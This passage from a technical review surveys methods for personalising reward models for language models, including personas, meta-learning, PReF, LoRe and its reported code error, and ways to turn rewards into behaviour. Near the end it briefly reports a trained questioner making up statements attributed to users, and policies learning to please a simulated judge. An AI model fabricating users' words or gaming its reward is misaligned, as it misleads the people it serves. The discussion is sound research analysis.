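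reward gap = ½ × average choice / average response time

For a gap of 4, the average time is about 0.12, and the formula gives ½ × 0.96/0.12 = 4. One experiment used choices between pairs of foods made by 42 real people. The researchers gave a language model 16 past choices from groups of people it had not been trained on, and response times raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. Applying this to chatbots would be harder, because the time someone takes to compare two answers also depends on the length of the answers and the person's reading speed.

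### Written personas

A language model can also infer a user's preferences and write them down before judging anything new. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does this with the five to fifteen comparisons a typical user provides.

For each pair in a random subset of the user's past comparisons, a language model guesses which response the user preferred and explains why. The system discards the explanation if the guess was wrong. It repeats this for ten subsets and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict held-out comparisons by the same user. The language model uses these explanations to write a persona, a short description of the user. The system then searches in a similar way for the user's most informative past comparisons. Finally, a language model judges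 new responses with the persona and those comparisons in its prompt.

Checking explanations against held-back choices helps to show which of several possible reasons lay behind a choice. If Ana picked a long answer that was also friendlier, her choice doesn't show which quality she liked. An explanation based on length should help to predict her other choices only if length matters to her. But with so few comparisons to check against, a wrong explanation can pass by luck.

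Ryan and colleagues tested the method on real people's choices from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. They kept only comparisons on which five automated judges disagreed strongly, so general quality was a poor guide to the user's choice. The table shows the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
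|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected comparisons | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and selected comparisons | 62.0% | 57.0% |

All of the improvement here came from the comparisons, and adding the persona made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points for Chatbot Arena and just over 1 for PRISM. For an 8-billion-parameter model on Chatbot Arena, the full method did better when the instructions for writing personas came from the larger model, raising accuracy from 53.7% to 61.6%. Users can also read and correct a persona, which they can't do with a user vector.

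### Learning a good starting point

A system can change a few of the reward model's weights for each user instead of describing the user to a fixed model. Because each user provides so little data, the result depends heavily on the starting weights. Meta-learning trains these starting weights so that a small adjustment is enough to adapt the model to a new person.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this to reward models in *One Adapts to Any*. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of two base reward functions that all users share, so only two weights are personal. Training has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the system starts from the shared weights w₀ and takes one step to fit some of a user's comparisons:

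w_user = w₀ - α × gradient of the prediction error

The gradient measures how the error changes with each weight, and α sets the step size. In the outer loop, the system measures how well the adjusted weights predict that user's other comparisons. It then changes w₀ and the base reward functions so that future steps of the same kind lead to more accurate predictions.

Suppose one base function rewards detail and the other rewards brevity, and both weights start at 0.5. In one pair, the long answer scores 1 higher on detail and 1 lower on brevity than the short answer, so their weighted scores are equal and the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If Ana picks the long answer and α is 0.4, her weights become 0.7 for detail and 0.3 for brevity, and the model now gives the long answer a 60% chance on similar pairs. If Ben picks the short answer, his weights become 0.3 and 0.7. Starting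 weights that strongly favoured detail would suit Ana, but correcting them for Ben would take more of his choices.

The outer loop also weights users more heavily if the model still predicts their choices badly after the step. Otherwise, training could improve average predictions mainly by fitting users who are easy to predict.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on the choices of 1,287 real people in PRISM, who had an average of six conversations each. Half were left out of training and supplied a few comparisons afterwards. Accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 64.4% for a shared reward function and 64.3% for VPL. With newer embeddings (the numerical summaries of text that the method takes as input), accuracy was 65.3%, but this could reflect better embeddings as well as better personalisation. On a dataset of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, the method reached 68.8% with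 100 training comparisons per person, compared with 67.8% for a shared reward function.

Fitting each user's weights independently, without meta-learning, reduced accuracy on PRISM to 63.1%, below that of the shared reward function. Personal weights can therefore reduce accuracy when their starting values are poor. Even with meta-learning, accuracy was only about 38% for the worst-served tenth of users. Some of those users may have unusual preferences, but with only a few test conversations per person, some very low scores will occur by chance.

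### Writing choices into the weights

Wang and colleagues designed a method to fix the problem that their label-reversal test revealed. Preference-aligned test-time training changes some of a language model's weights while it reads a user's past comparisons. For each comparison, the update is:

W_new = W_old + η × v × (k_chosen - k_rejected)ᵀ

W is a table of weights inside the model. k_chosen and k_rejected are lists of numbers the model computes at the end of the chosen and rejected responses. v is a direction associated with higher rewards, and η sets the size of the change. The symbol ᵀ means that the product of the two lists is a table the same size as W.

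The model then computes a list k for each new response. In a simplified version of the model with a single layer, the update changes the response's reward in proportion to:

η × (similarity of k to k_chosen - similarity of k to k_rejected)

Suppose η is 0.5, and a new long answer has a similarity of 0.8 to an answer Ana chose and 0.3 to the one she rejected. Ignoring a constant factor, its reward rises by 0.25. If she had made the opposite choice, it would fall by 0.25. The labels therefore determine the direction of every change, whereas an ordinary in-context model has to learn what the labels mean.

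Reversing the labels does not always reverse the prediction, because the original weights may favour one response strongly enough to outweigh the update. In the same test as before, 77.81% of the initially correct predictions changed, compared with 14.05% for in-context learning. The method also evaluated new responses 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, because it does not reprocess the user's history each time.

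The method predicted preferences more accurately than all the others tested. Its largest gain over the next best method was 5.85 percentage points, on UF-P-2, where it reached 75.40% and meta-learning reached 69.55%. All of these tests used the same small models and simulated users.

### Constructed users and real people

The next table shows results from Wang and colleagues on UF-P-2 and from Cai and colleagues on PRISM. The models differ, so the useful comparison is between each method and the shared reward function in the same column.

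| Method | UF-P-2 (two constructed users) | PRISM (real people) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward function | 49.9% | 64.4% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 64.3% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | Not tested |
| SynthesizeMe, with further training | Not tested | 64.4% |
| Meta-learning | 69.6% | 64.9% |
| Preference-aligned test-time training | 75.4% | Not tested |

Meta-learning gained almost 20 percentage points on the constructed users but half a point on the real ones. The constructed dataset, UF-P-2, contains only pairs on which its two users disagree, and each user follows a single rule, so knowing which user is choosing helps as much as it can. Real people agree on many pairs and choose less consistently. Kirk and colleagues found a similarly small gain when real people rated chatbots.

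VPL's result is also far below the 74.75% that Poddar and colleagues reported on UF-P-2. Wang and colleagues used different language models and gave VPL four comparisons per user instead of eight. They do not say whether VPL's posterior had collapsed, but a collapsed encoder would produce an accuracy of 50% on this dataset.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well existing reward models could identify the response that suits a particular user. The best accuracy was 75.94%, and personalised reward models adapted for the benchmark often scored below general ones. But the main evaluation withheld the user's profile, so a model had to make the same prediction for everyone who asked the same question and saw the same two answers. The scores therefore don't measure how well a model uses information about a person. A high score can result from general standards that match what users tend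 to want, or from clues in the question. To measure personalisation, researchers could test the same model with the user's own profile, with no profile and with someone else's. A model that personalises should do best with the user's own profile and worst with the profile of a user with opposite tastes.

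## Rewards built as weighted sums of shared components

The meta-learning method that Cai and colleagues tested gives each user two weights, one for each of two shared reward functions. Several other methods make the same assumption, usually with more components:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a short list of scores for response y to prompt x, which are the same for every user. The weights w_u form the user vector for user u. The reward is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for it.

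Suppose the components measure brevity and formality, and one response scores 0.8 higher than another on brevity and 0.4 higher on formality.

| User | Brevity weight | Formality weight | Reward gap | Chance of preferring the briefer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1.5 | -0.5 | 1.5 × 0.8 - 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0 | 73% |
| Ana | -1 | 1 | -1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = -0.4 | 40% |

Ana dislikes brevity but likes formality, so the model predicts that she will only mildly prefer the longer, less formal response.

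Learning the components takes comparisons from many people, but each new user then requires estimating only a few weights. However, a user's weights are the same for every prompt. Ana may want detailed answers about her work and brief ones about recipes, but the sum can represent this only if one of the components already treats the two subjects differently.

### How PReF learns the components and the weights

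*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, a method that starts with a table that has a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses, and an entry for each recorded choice. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, approximates the table with a short list of numbers for each user and another for each pair. For example, if half the users always pick the longer response and half the shorter one, one number per user and one per pair can reproduce every choice.

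A neural network then learns to predict each pair's numbers from the text, so that it can also score new responses. Next, training adjusts the network and the users' weights together to maximise the probability of the recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry model. This step needs a good starting point because it has many local optima. Starting from random numbers instead made the results vary much more between runs.

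Different sets of components can explain the same choices equally well. For example, doubling every component score and halving every weight leaves all the rewards unchanged, and so does mixing the components in more complicated ways if the weights are adjusted to match. PReF therefore penalises large user weights to keep the values in a reasonable range. A component may not match anything a person would recognise, although some of PReF's resembled traits such as formality and conciseness.

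For a new user, PReF keeps the components fixed and fits only the weights, a much easier problem with a single best solution. It chooses each comparison according to how uncertain the predicted reward gap is:

uncertainty = √(dᵀH⁻¹d), where H = βI + the sum of p(1 - p)ddᵀ over past comparisons

Here d is the list of differences between two responses' component scores, p is the predicted probability of the user's choice in a past comparison, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The table H records how much the past comparisons reveal about each weight. (I is a table with ones on the diagonal, so β is the starting value for every weight.)

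Suppose Ana first compares two responses that differ by 1 in brevity and not at all in formality, and picks the longer one. With β = 0.1, her fitted brevity weight is about -1.6 and p is 0.84, so the entry in H for brevity rises from 0.1 to 0.24 while the entry for formality stays at 0.1. The uncertainty is now 2.1 for another pair that differs by 1 in brevity and 3.2 for a pair that differs by 1 in formality, so PReF selects the formality pair next. When the model could already predict the choice, p(1 - p) is small and the comparison barely reduces the uncertainty.

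In a test with simulated users, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Choosing questions carefully made little difference for CAPE, perhaps because every CAPE question is directly about a preference, whereas two randomly chosen responses may hardly differ in anything the user cares about.

### PReF's study with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. (The paper reports individual results for 25 of them.) Each volunteer saw 30 prompts, each with two answers, and picked the better answer or neither. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15 comparisons, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was personalised. The volunteers did not know that the task had two parts.

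Volunteers preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some preferred them almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

The researchers could not retrain GPT-4o to follow a volunteer's reward function, so they had it revise each default answer many times, each time with a random combination of traits such as "concise" and "confident". PReF then picked the revision with the highest predicted reward for that volunteer. This keeps the content of the two answers similar, but only the personalised answer had been revised and selected. If most people liked, say, a more confident tone, answers selected for that tone would beat the default even if every volunteer had received the same style. That could explain part of the 67%, but this is an inference, since the study did not compare the personalised answers with answers tuned to someone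 else.

Of the preferences behind PReF's results, only the volunteers' choices came from real people. The components in the volunteer study came from the Attributes dataset, in which GPT-4o played 84 users, each with two assigned traits, and judged the same 100 pairs of responses as each one. On this dataset, PReF's answers beat unpersonalised ones 85% of the time after 20 comparisons, compared with 80% for VPL.

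The paper also reports results on PRISM, but with judgements from GPT-4o instead of PRISM's participants. Shenfeld and colleagues needed many users' judgements of the same pairs, which PRISM does not have, so they had GPT-4o play the participants and supply about 50 judgements per pair. PReF's win rate of 80.2% after ten comparisons therefore shows that it can satisfy GPT-4o's imitations of these people.

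### PRISM and Community Alignment

Most tests of weighted sums on real preferences use one of two datasets. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. In each, participants wrote an opening message, saw answers from up to four of 21 language models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the system recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. Researchers turn the ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as the preferred one.

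Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, created the second, Community Alignment, with annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Sets of answers judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median per person | 19 | 67 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Prompts judged by ten or more people | None | 2,582 |
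| Source of the answers | 21 models answering independently | Mostly one model asked for several contrasting answers |

The last row reflects a criticism of PRISM. If someone grieving wants religious comfort and all the answers are secular, their choice cannot reveal that preference. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues took four answers from a single model to everyday questions, 60% to 80% of the sets contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasised economic and physical security. They also had GPT-4o relabel PRISM's answers according to such values, but fine-tuning models on those labels hardly changed the models. When they fine-tuned on contrasting answers to the same prompts instead, the resulting models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time, with GPT-4o again as the judge.

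A separate survey of 15,000 people in the five countries found wide differences within each country when people chose between answers written to express different values. Each person's score was based on about 14 choices across two dimensions of values, so some of the variation is due to chance.

### LoRe and non-negative weights

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum, but each user's weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. Each user's preferences are then a mixture of the same basic tastes. LoRe computes the components from the embeddings of an existing reward model, which it leaves unchanged, and for a new user it fits only the weights.

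LoRe cannot give Ana a weight of -1 on brevity. It needs another component that rewards length, and she would put her weight on that one. With a single component, every user has a weight of 1 and therefore the same reward function. Because weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, no user's reward gap between two responses can be larger than the largest gap among the components. At least one component must therefore have a gap as large as that of the user with the strongest preference.

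The published results looked like strong evidence that weighted sums capture real preferences. On PRISM, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of choices, compared with 62.5% for a shared reward function and 61.4% for VPL. It did equally well for people outside the training data, even though they averaged fewer than four comparisons each.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in the code released with LoRe. The code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected response as a Python list, so the rejected response still had the list's brackets and quotation marks when the code prepared the text for the reward model. A model could therefore identify the preferred response by its lack of brackets. Testing on new comparisons did not expose the error because the test data had the same flaw.

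Correcting the error lowered accuracy from about 98% to 59%, roughly what the existing reward model achieved without further training. Eldagla and colleagues say, citing private correspondence with LoRe's authors, that the error affected the published accuracies. The exact size of the error in the published figure is unclear, because the released code produced the 98%, while the published accuracy was 71.0%.

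The researchers also corrected a mistake in LoRe's optional penalty, which is meant to keep its components close to the existing model's reward. The code had instead loaded an unrelated column of numbers from inside the network. Neither this mistake nor the first is a flaw in the idea of weighted sums, but the 71.0% result no longer supports that idea.

### Adding uncertainty about the weights

Many sets of weights can fit a handful of comparisons, but PReF and LoRe each use a single best estimate to score answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead represents each user as a normal distribution over a space of preferences, with a mean and a variance in every dimension.

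As in VPL, an encoder reads the user's comparisons. It produces a separate bell curve for each one and combines them, giving more weight to those with smaller variance. If one comparison gives an estimate of 1 with variance 1, and another gives 0 with variance 4, the combined estimate is 0.8 with variance 0.8. The combined variance shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

Each component has a bell curve in the same space, and a user puts more weight on components whose curves are closer to their own. The distance takes both the means and the spreads into account. The weights are again non-negative and add up to 1. The model then adjusts its prediction according to how much the components disagree:

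P(A preferred to B) = σ(m/√(1 + πs²/8))

Here σ is the logistic function, m is the weighted average of the components' reward gaps, and s² is the weighted variance of those gaps. Suppose one component favours response A by 3 and another favours B by 1. For a user with equal weights, m is 1 and s² is 4. The model predicts a 65% chance that this user chooses A, rather than the 73% that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives for a gap of 1. If a user puts all their weight on one component, s² is 0 and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

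On PRISM's real choices, the method was 61.8% accurate, compared with 60.1% for a shared reward function and 60.0% for LoRe, which the researchers ran themselves with a different language model. The method's predicted probabilities were also closer to how often people made those choices, with an average gap of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the shared reward function.

It is hard to tell how much of the 1.7-point gain in accuracy comes from personal weights, because the method also has several components and a different training objective. With the ordinary objective, its accuracy fell to 58.2%, below that of the shared reward function. A fairer test would give every user the same weights and keep everything else unchanged.

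### Separating the shared and personal parts

Reward Basis Decomposition makes that comparison possible by splitting each user's weights in two:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

All users share the weights w̄, and δ_u is the difference between user u's weights and w̄. For Ben and Ana, w̄ could be (0.25, 0.25), with δ equal to (1.25, -0.75) for Ben and (-1.25, 0.75) for Ana. Setting δ to zero gives both of them a 57% chance of preferring the briefer response. If personal weights matter, this should make predictions worse. Unlike LoRe, the method allows negative weights, so a single component can serve people with opposite tastes.

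Eldagla and colleagues applied it to 200 English-speaking users from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Its accuracy was about 67%, three percentage points above the existing reward model it was built on, while the corrected LoRe scored three points below that model. LoRe had clearly memorised its training comparisons, since it fitted 99.5% of them but predicted only 61% of new ones.

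Setting δ to zero changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs, so the entire improvement over the existing reward model came from the shared part. The researchers checked whether their penalty on large personal weights had suppressed a real effect, but removing it made no difference. Looking only at the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons each made no difference either.

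They also tried the method on 60 new users, keeping the components and the shared weights fixed.

| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy with shared weights | Accuracy with personal weights added |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Personal weights never helped. The losses are small and uncertain, but with five or ten comparisons the method probably fitted noise.

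A shared reward learned from PRISM was only 59.8% accurate on Community Alignment, worse than the existing reward model's 63.6%, so what counts as a common preference depends on the people, prompts and answers in the dataset. The researchers also tried to identify what the shared part rewards by comparing it with examples of concepts such as confidence and fluency. It seemed to reward confidence and penalise repetition, but these labels depended partly on which language model had written the examples. For repetition, examples from two models gave opposite results.

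### Could the method have found personal preferences?

A method may find no differences between users because it can't detect them. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who liked some of ten qualities and disliked others, and had them all judge the same pairs of responses. For 37% of the pairs, at least two users disagreed about which response was better. In one run, a shared reward was 52% accurate, while each user's own reward was 91% accurate.

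The researchers then planted a preference in the real PRISM data. They chose a direction in the 4,096-dimensional embeddings, removed any existing preference along it, and split the users into two groups with opposite preferences along it. With about 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so too little data per user cannot fully explain the result on PRISM.

However, the planted preference was strong. At the weakest level reported, its size was half the typical distance between the embeddings of a preferred and a rejected response. By my simplest estimate, it would account for a fifth of the squared distance for a typical pair, compared with 1/4,096 for an average direction. Real preferences may be much weaker, or spread over many directions. Even with the artificial users, the method matched only about half of them to their own preferences rather than someone else's.

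### Comparing with another user's weights

Eldagla and colleagues also scored each user's choices with another user's weights. With artificial users, this lowered accuracy from 91% to about 58%. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference in accuracy was about zero.

This comparison should also include a shared reward function. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026), a study of recommender systems, distinguishes between whether weights match the right user and whether they are useful. Suppose Ana's own weights predict 65% of her choices, Ben's weights predict 55% of Ana's choices, and the best shared weights predict 66%. Ana's weights reflect her tastes, but the shared ones would serve her better. The study swaps weights only between users with similar amounts of activity, since very active users may differ from others in ways unrelated to taste.

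Swapping a user's whole history is harder to interpret because, as *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) points out, another person's history differs in subject as well as in preferences. If Ana writes about law and Ben about cooking, his history may be less useful for her next legal question even if they like the same style. This difference in subject would make personalisation look more effective than it is, so it is unlikely to explain why Eldagla and colleagues found no advantage.

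Other studies have found that matching the user has some effect. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator who knew nothing about the user preferred answers written without a user profile in 62.5% of comparisons. Showing the evaluator the user's profile lowered this to 54.8%. Replacing that profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of the drop, so the rest came from showing any profile at all. Even with the right profile, the evaluator slightly favoured the unpersonalised answers. Similarly, annotators in the study by Zhang, Liu and August often rated generic answers at least as highly as personalised ones.

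*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) offers stronger evidence that individual differences can be learned. It gives a language model examples of one person's judgements and asks it to predict that person's other judgements. It then compares these predictions with ones based on other evaluators' examples, using items that several people had judged. The person's own examples worked better for 20 of 21 people on helpfulness and 15 of 21 on harmlessness. If both kinds of example were equally good, a result of 15 or more out of 21 would occur about 4% of the time. The advantage was negligible with one example and grew with more, as one would expect if the model was learning about the person.

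### Why the results differ

PReF's volunteers preferred personalised answers to default ones, while Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights did not improve predictions. Both results can be right, because a method can beat the default by learning what people generally like.

The chatbot experiment by Kirk and colleagues made both comparisons with real people. Their personalised chatbot also used a weighted sum, but to produce a user vector that guided the chatbot directly rather than a reward. On a 100-point scale, it scored 5.78 points higher than the generic model, while a chatbot trained on everyone's pooled ratings scored 4.33 points higher than the generic model. Three-quarters of the gain therefore did not require personal weights. Some of the gain came from longer answers. When participants chose between opening responses, every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of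 a response being chosen by 1.57. The personalised chatbot still had an advantage over the generic one after the researchers adjusted for length.

We can't apply the three-quarters figure to PReF, which used different models, people and answers. There may also have been more to personalise in PReF, because its candidate answers deliberately differed in traits such as length and humour. The models in PRISM were instructed to stay within 50 words, so a preference for long answers had little chance to show. This explanation works less well for Community Alignment, whose answers were also meant to contrast.

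The null result from Eldagla and colleagues covers only rewards that are linear in the embeddings of one reward model, which its developers had trained to judge general quality. Such embeddings may lose details that matter only to some people, and no choice of weights could then recover them. PReF, by contrast, trains the network that computes its components, and *PERSONAJUDGE* uses a language model to interpret a person's examples.

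Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, make small changes inside the reward model for each user instead of using a weighted sum, and part of each change is shared by all users. Their method predicted people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts with 74.65% accuracy, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. A more flexible model may therefore predict preferences slightly better than a weighted sum, but this comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from personalisation.

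Repeating PReF's volunteer study could settle whether its gains come from personalisation. Each volunteer would compare answers chosen with their own weights, another volunteer's weights and the group's average weights. If the answers chosen with average weights also won about 67% of the time against GPT-4o's defaults, a single improved style would serve these volunteers as well as personalisation.

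## Turning a personalised reward into behaviour

A reward function only scores responses, so every personalised system needs a way to turn scores into behaviour. In PReF's volunteer study, for example, the reward function picked from answers that GPT-4o had written.

| Route | Cost for each user | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a separate policy | A full training run | A reward for that user | Too expensive for most services |
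| Choose among several responses | Several responses, all scored, for every answer | A reward for that user | Picks a response that the reward overrates |
| Steer generation | One response, with extra computation along the way | A reward that works on unfinished responses | Misjudges how a response will turn out |
| Blend trained models | Little, once the models exist | Training data for each objective, and the user's weights | Cannot serve a preference outside the fixed objectives |
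| Train on simulated conversations | Only the conversation itself | Thousands of user profiles and a simulated user | Learns what pleases the simulated user |

VPL's policy, which takes a user vector as input, is another way to avoid a training run for each user.

### Choosing among several responses

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from an ordinary language model, scores each with the user's reward function, and returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose the model writes four answers to a question from Ana and Ben. Ben's weights are again 1.5 for brevity and -0.5 for formality, and Ana's are -1 for brevity and 1 for formality.

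| Answer | Brevity | Formality | Ben's reward | Ana's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and casual | 0.9 | 0.1 | **1.30** | -0.80 |
| Short and formal | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Long and casual | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Long and formal | 0.1 | 0.8 | -0.25 | **0.70** |

Ben gets the first answer and Ana gets the last. With the average of their weights, 0.25 for each component, both would get the short, formal answer, which is neither user's favourite.

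The method can only choose among responses the model has already generated, so its result depends on whether a good one is among them. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, tested this on nine datasets of headlines, paraphrased tweets, answers to questions and explanations of recommendations. They sampled up to 64 responses per prompt and measured how closely the wording of each matched a reference text for that user. The best match kept improving as the number of responses increased to 64.

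Four general reward models, prompted with the user's profile, mostly did not select these responses. With 64 candidates, the best model achieved at most 23% of the possible improvement, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets. On long answers to questions, choosing with a reward model never beat choosing a response at random. These models reward general quality, so a larger pool creates more chances of selecting an impressive answer that is wrong for the user.

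The possible improvement is probably overstated, because some responses will match the reference by luck. A second overlap measure ranked the same response best in only 12% to 37% of cases.

Ma and colleagues then trained a much smaller scoring network, with about 3 million parameters. It uses numbers the language model has already computed for the question, the profile and the response, so it doesn't have to process the text again. By comparison, scoring 64 responses with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about as much computation as generating them. The small network beat the general reward models on every dataset, and its results usually kept improving as the pool of responses grew. However, it may have learned partly how people in each dataset tend to write, rather than how individuals differ. No users judged the results.

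### Steering generation

A system can also apply the reward while it writes a single response. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to a list of probabilities. The system adjusts these with a value estimate, V, which predicts the reward of the finished response if it continues with a given token:

new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(β × V)

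Suppose the model opens with "In short" 60% of the time and then gives one of the two short answers above with equal probability. Otherwise it opens with "To understand" and gives one of the long ones. For Ben, the average rewards are 1.03 for the short answers and -0.03 for the long ones. For Ana, they are -0.35 and 0.35. With β = 1, the chance of "In short" rises to 81% for Ben and falls to 43% for Ana.

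Most reward models learn from complete responses and may score half a sentence inaccurately. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) instead train a reward model that scores each next token, so that one language model can serve different preferences without retraining.

Ma and colleagues steer the language model only when it is unsure of the next token. Their scoring network calculates which change to the model's internal numbers would most increase the predicted reward, and the system raises the scores of tokens that fit this change. Averaged across headlines, tweets and answers to questions, this method did about as well as choosing the best of two to four responses, while writing only one. But on news headlines it did worse than no steering.

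Accuracy on comparisons is a poor guide to how well a reward model works in these roles. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) reports that accuracy "fails catastrophically" for selecting reward models to steer generation. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ranked six general reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the responses obtained with them. The correlation between the rankings was 0.26 when the models were used to choose the best of 16 responses and 0.37 when they were used to train a policy, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With only six models, correlations this low could easily arise by chance. The reward models also had no information about the user, so the test is weak evidence about rewards fitted to one person.

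### Blending trained models

*Rewarded soups* (2023) trains several copies of the same language model, each on a different reward, and then averages their weights:

W_user = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ + ...

Here W₁ and W₂ contain all the weights of the first and second models, and the user's λ values are non-negative and add up to 1. If a weight is 2 in a model trained for brevity and 4 in a model trained for detail, that weight is 3.5 in the combined model for a user with λ values of 0.25 and 0.75. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original.

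Averaging models' weights does not necessarily average their behaviour. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = -1. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives a = b = 0, so the resulting network always returns 0. Copies of one model usually stay similar enough during further training to avoid this problem, which is why all the models need the same starting point.

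*Personalized soups* (2023) applied the idea to three choices: simple or expert, concise or informative, and friendly or unfriendly. Six models, one for each option, cover all eight combinations. With ten such choices, 20 models would cover 1,024 combinations. But the developers have to fix the list of objectives before training, so no mixture of these six models would help someone who wants religious comfort. The system must also still learn each user's λ values, by asking or by fitting them to comparisons.

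### Training on conversations with simulated users

The methods described so far treat each response separately and assume the system already has the user's reward. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui et al., 2025) presents RLPA, which trains a policy over whole conversations, starting with no prior information about the user.

GPT-4o-mini plays a user with an assigned profile, such as an age, occupation, location and interests, and has instructions to reveal it gradually. At every turn, the policy writes a reply and its current guess at the profile. It receives the sum of two rewards. The profile reward is:

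2 × correct attributes/(attributes guessed + attributes in the true profile)

If the true profile has ten attributes and the policy guesses six and gets four right, the reward is 8/16 = 0.5. One more guess would increase the expected reward if it had more than a 25% chance of being right. The formula therefore encourages the policy to guess attributes that the user has not mentioned, including marital status and family background.

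The second reward scores the reply. GPT-4o-mini plays the role of the user, whom a stranger has just added as a friend on the social network Weibo, and decides whether to keep talking. The reply earns 1 only if it is natural, relevant, logical, interesting and informative, and otherwise 0. This reward suits a companion better than an assistant, because a policy can earn it by being engaging without being useful.

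Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 3,821 profiles and tested it in ten-turn conversations with 74 new simulated users. GPT-4o judged the replies. The second column of results is for profiles with kinds of attributes not seen in training.

| Model | Familiar kinds of attributes | New kinds of attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Small model, trained on example replies | 44.3 | 24.4 |
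| Small model, trained directly on comparisons | 45.3 | 27.3 |
| Small model, trained with RLPA | 73.4 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o, told to check and revise its replies | 74.6 | 54.7 |

GPT-4o's average was slightly higher than the RLPA model's in both tests, although the paper's abstract says that the RLPA model surpasses GPT-4o. The result is still impressive for such a small model.

Much of the gain over the untrained model probably came from learning a style of chatting that the judge rated highly, rather than from personalisation. Each user's first message was "Hello", which revealed nothing about them, yet the RLPA model already scored 62.2 on its reply. Only the later increase, to 79.7 by the tenth turn, could come from learning about the user.

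Training with the reply reward alone gave an average score of 66.2, and adding the profile reward raised it by about seven points. The profile reward alone gave 45.5. The trained model also adapted when the user's preferences changed. When the researchers switched the user's profile at the sixth turn, its score fell to 70.3, then rose to 82.4 by the ninth. The score of the model trained directly on comparisons fell from 71.6 to 25.7.

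The simulated users, the rewards and the judge all came from OpenAI's GPT-4o family, so the policy may have learned what those models rate as a good conversation. Such training can go badly wrong when the simulated user doesn't object. In Bose and colleagues' experiment, a trained questioner made up statements and attributed them to its users.

### Rewarding a system for learning about the user

RLPA's profile reward depends on how good the current guess about the user is. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, instead reward the change in the system's beliefs about the user after each turn, in addition to the usual reward at the end of the conversation. This gives the agent a reason to learn about a new user early on. They tested this in simulated teacher-student lessons and in conversations that recommend exercise.

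The measure of learning used in such a reward matters. When Ana asked "but why?", the probability that she likes long answers rose from 30% to 63%. If the reward is the increase in the probability of the user's true type, which is known for a simulated user, the agent earns 0.33. If the reward is the reduction in entropy, the agent loses 0.07 bits, because 63% is closer to 50% than 30% is. Rewarding entropy reduction would therefore discourage a question that corrected a mistaken belief, and could reward the agent for becoming more confident in a false one.

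With the first measure, the rewards over a conversation add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so the agent cannot gain by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same fact. It can still gain by learning things that don't affect its answers, unless the designers also subtract a penalty for asking questions.

### Training on a million personas

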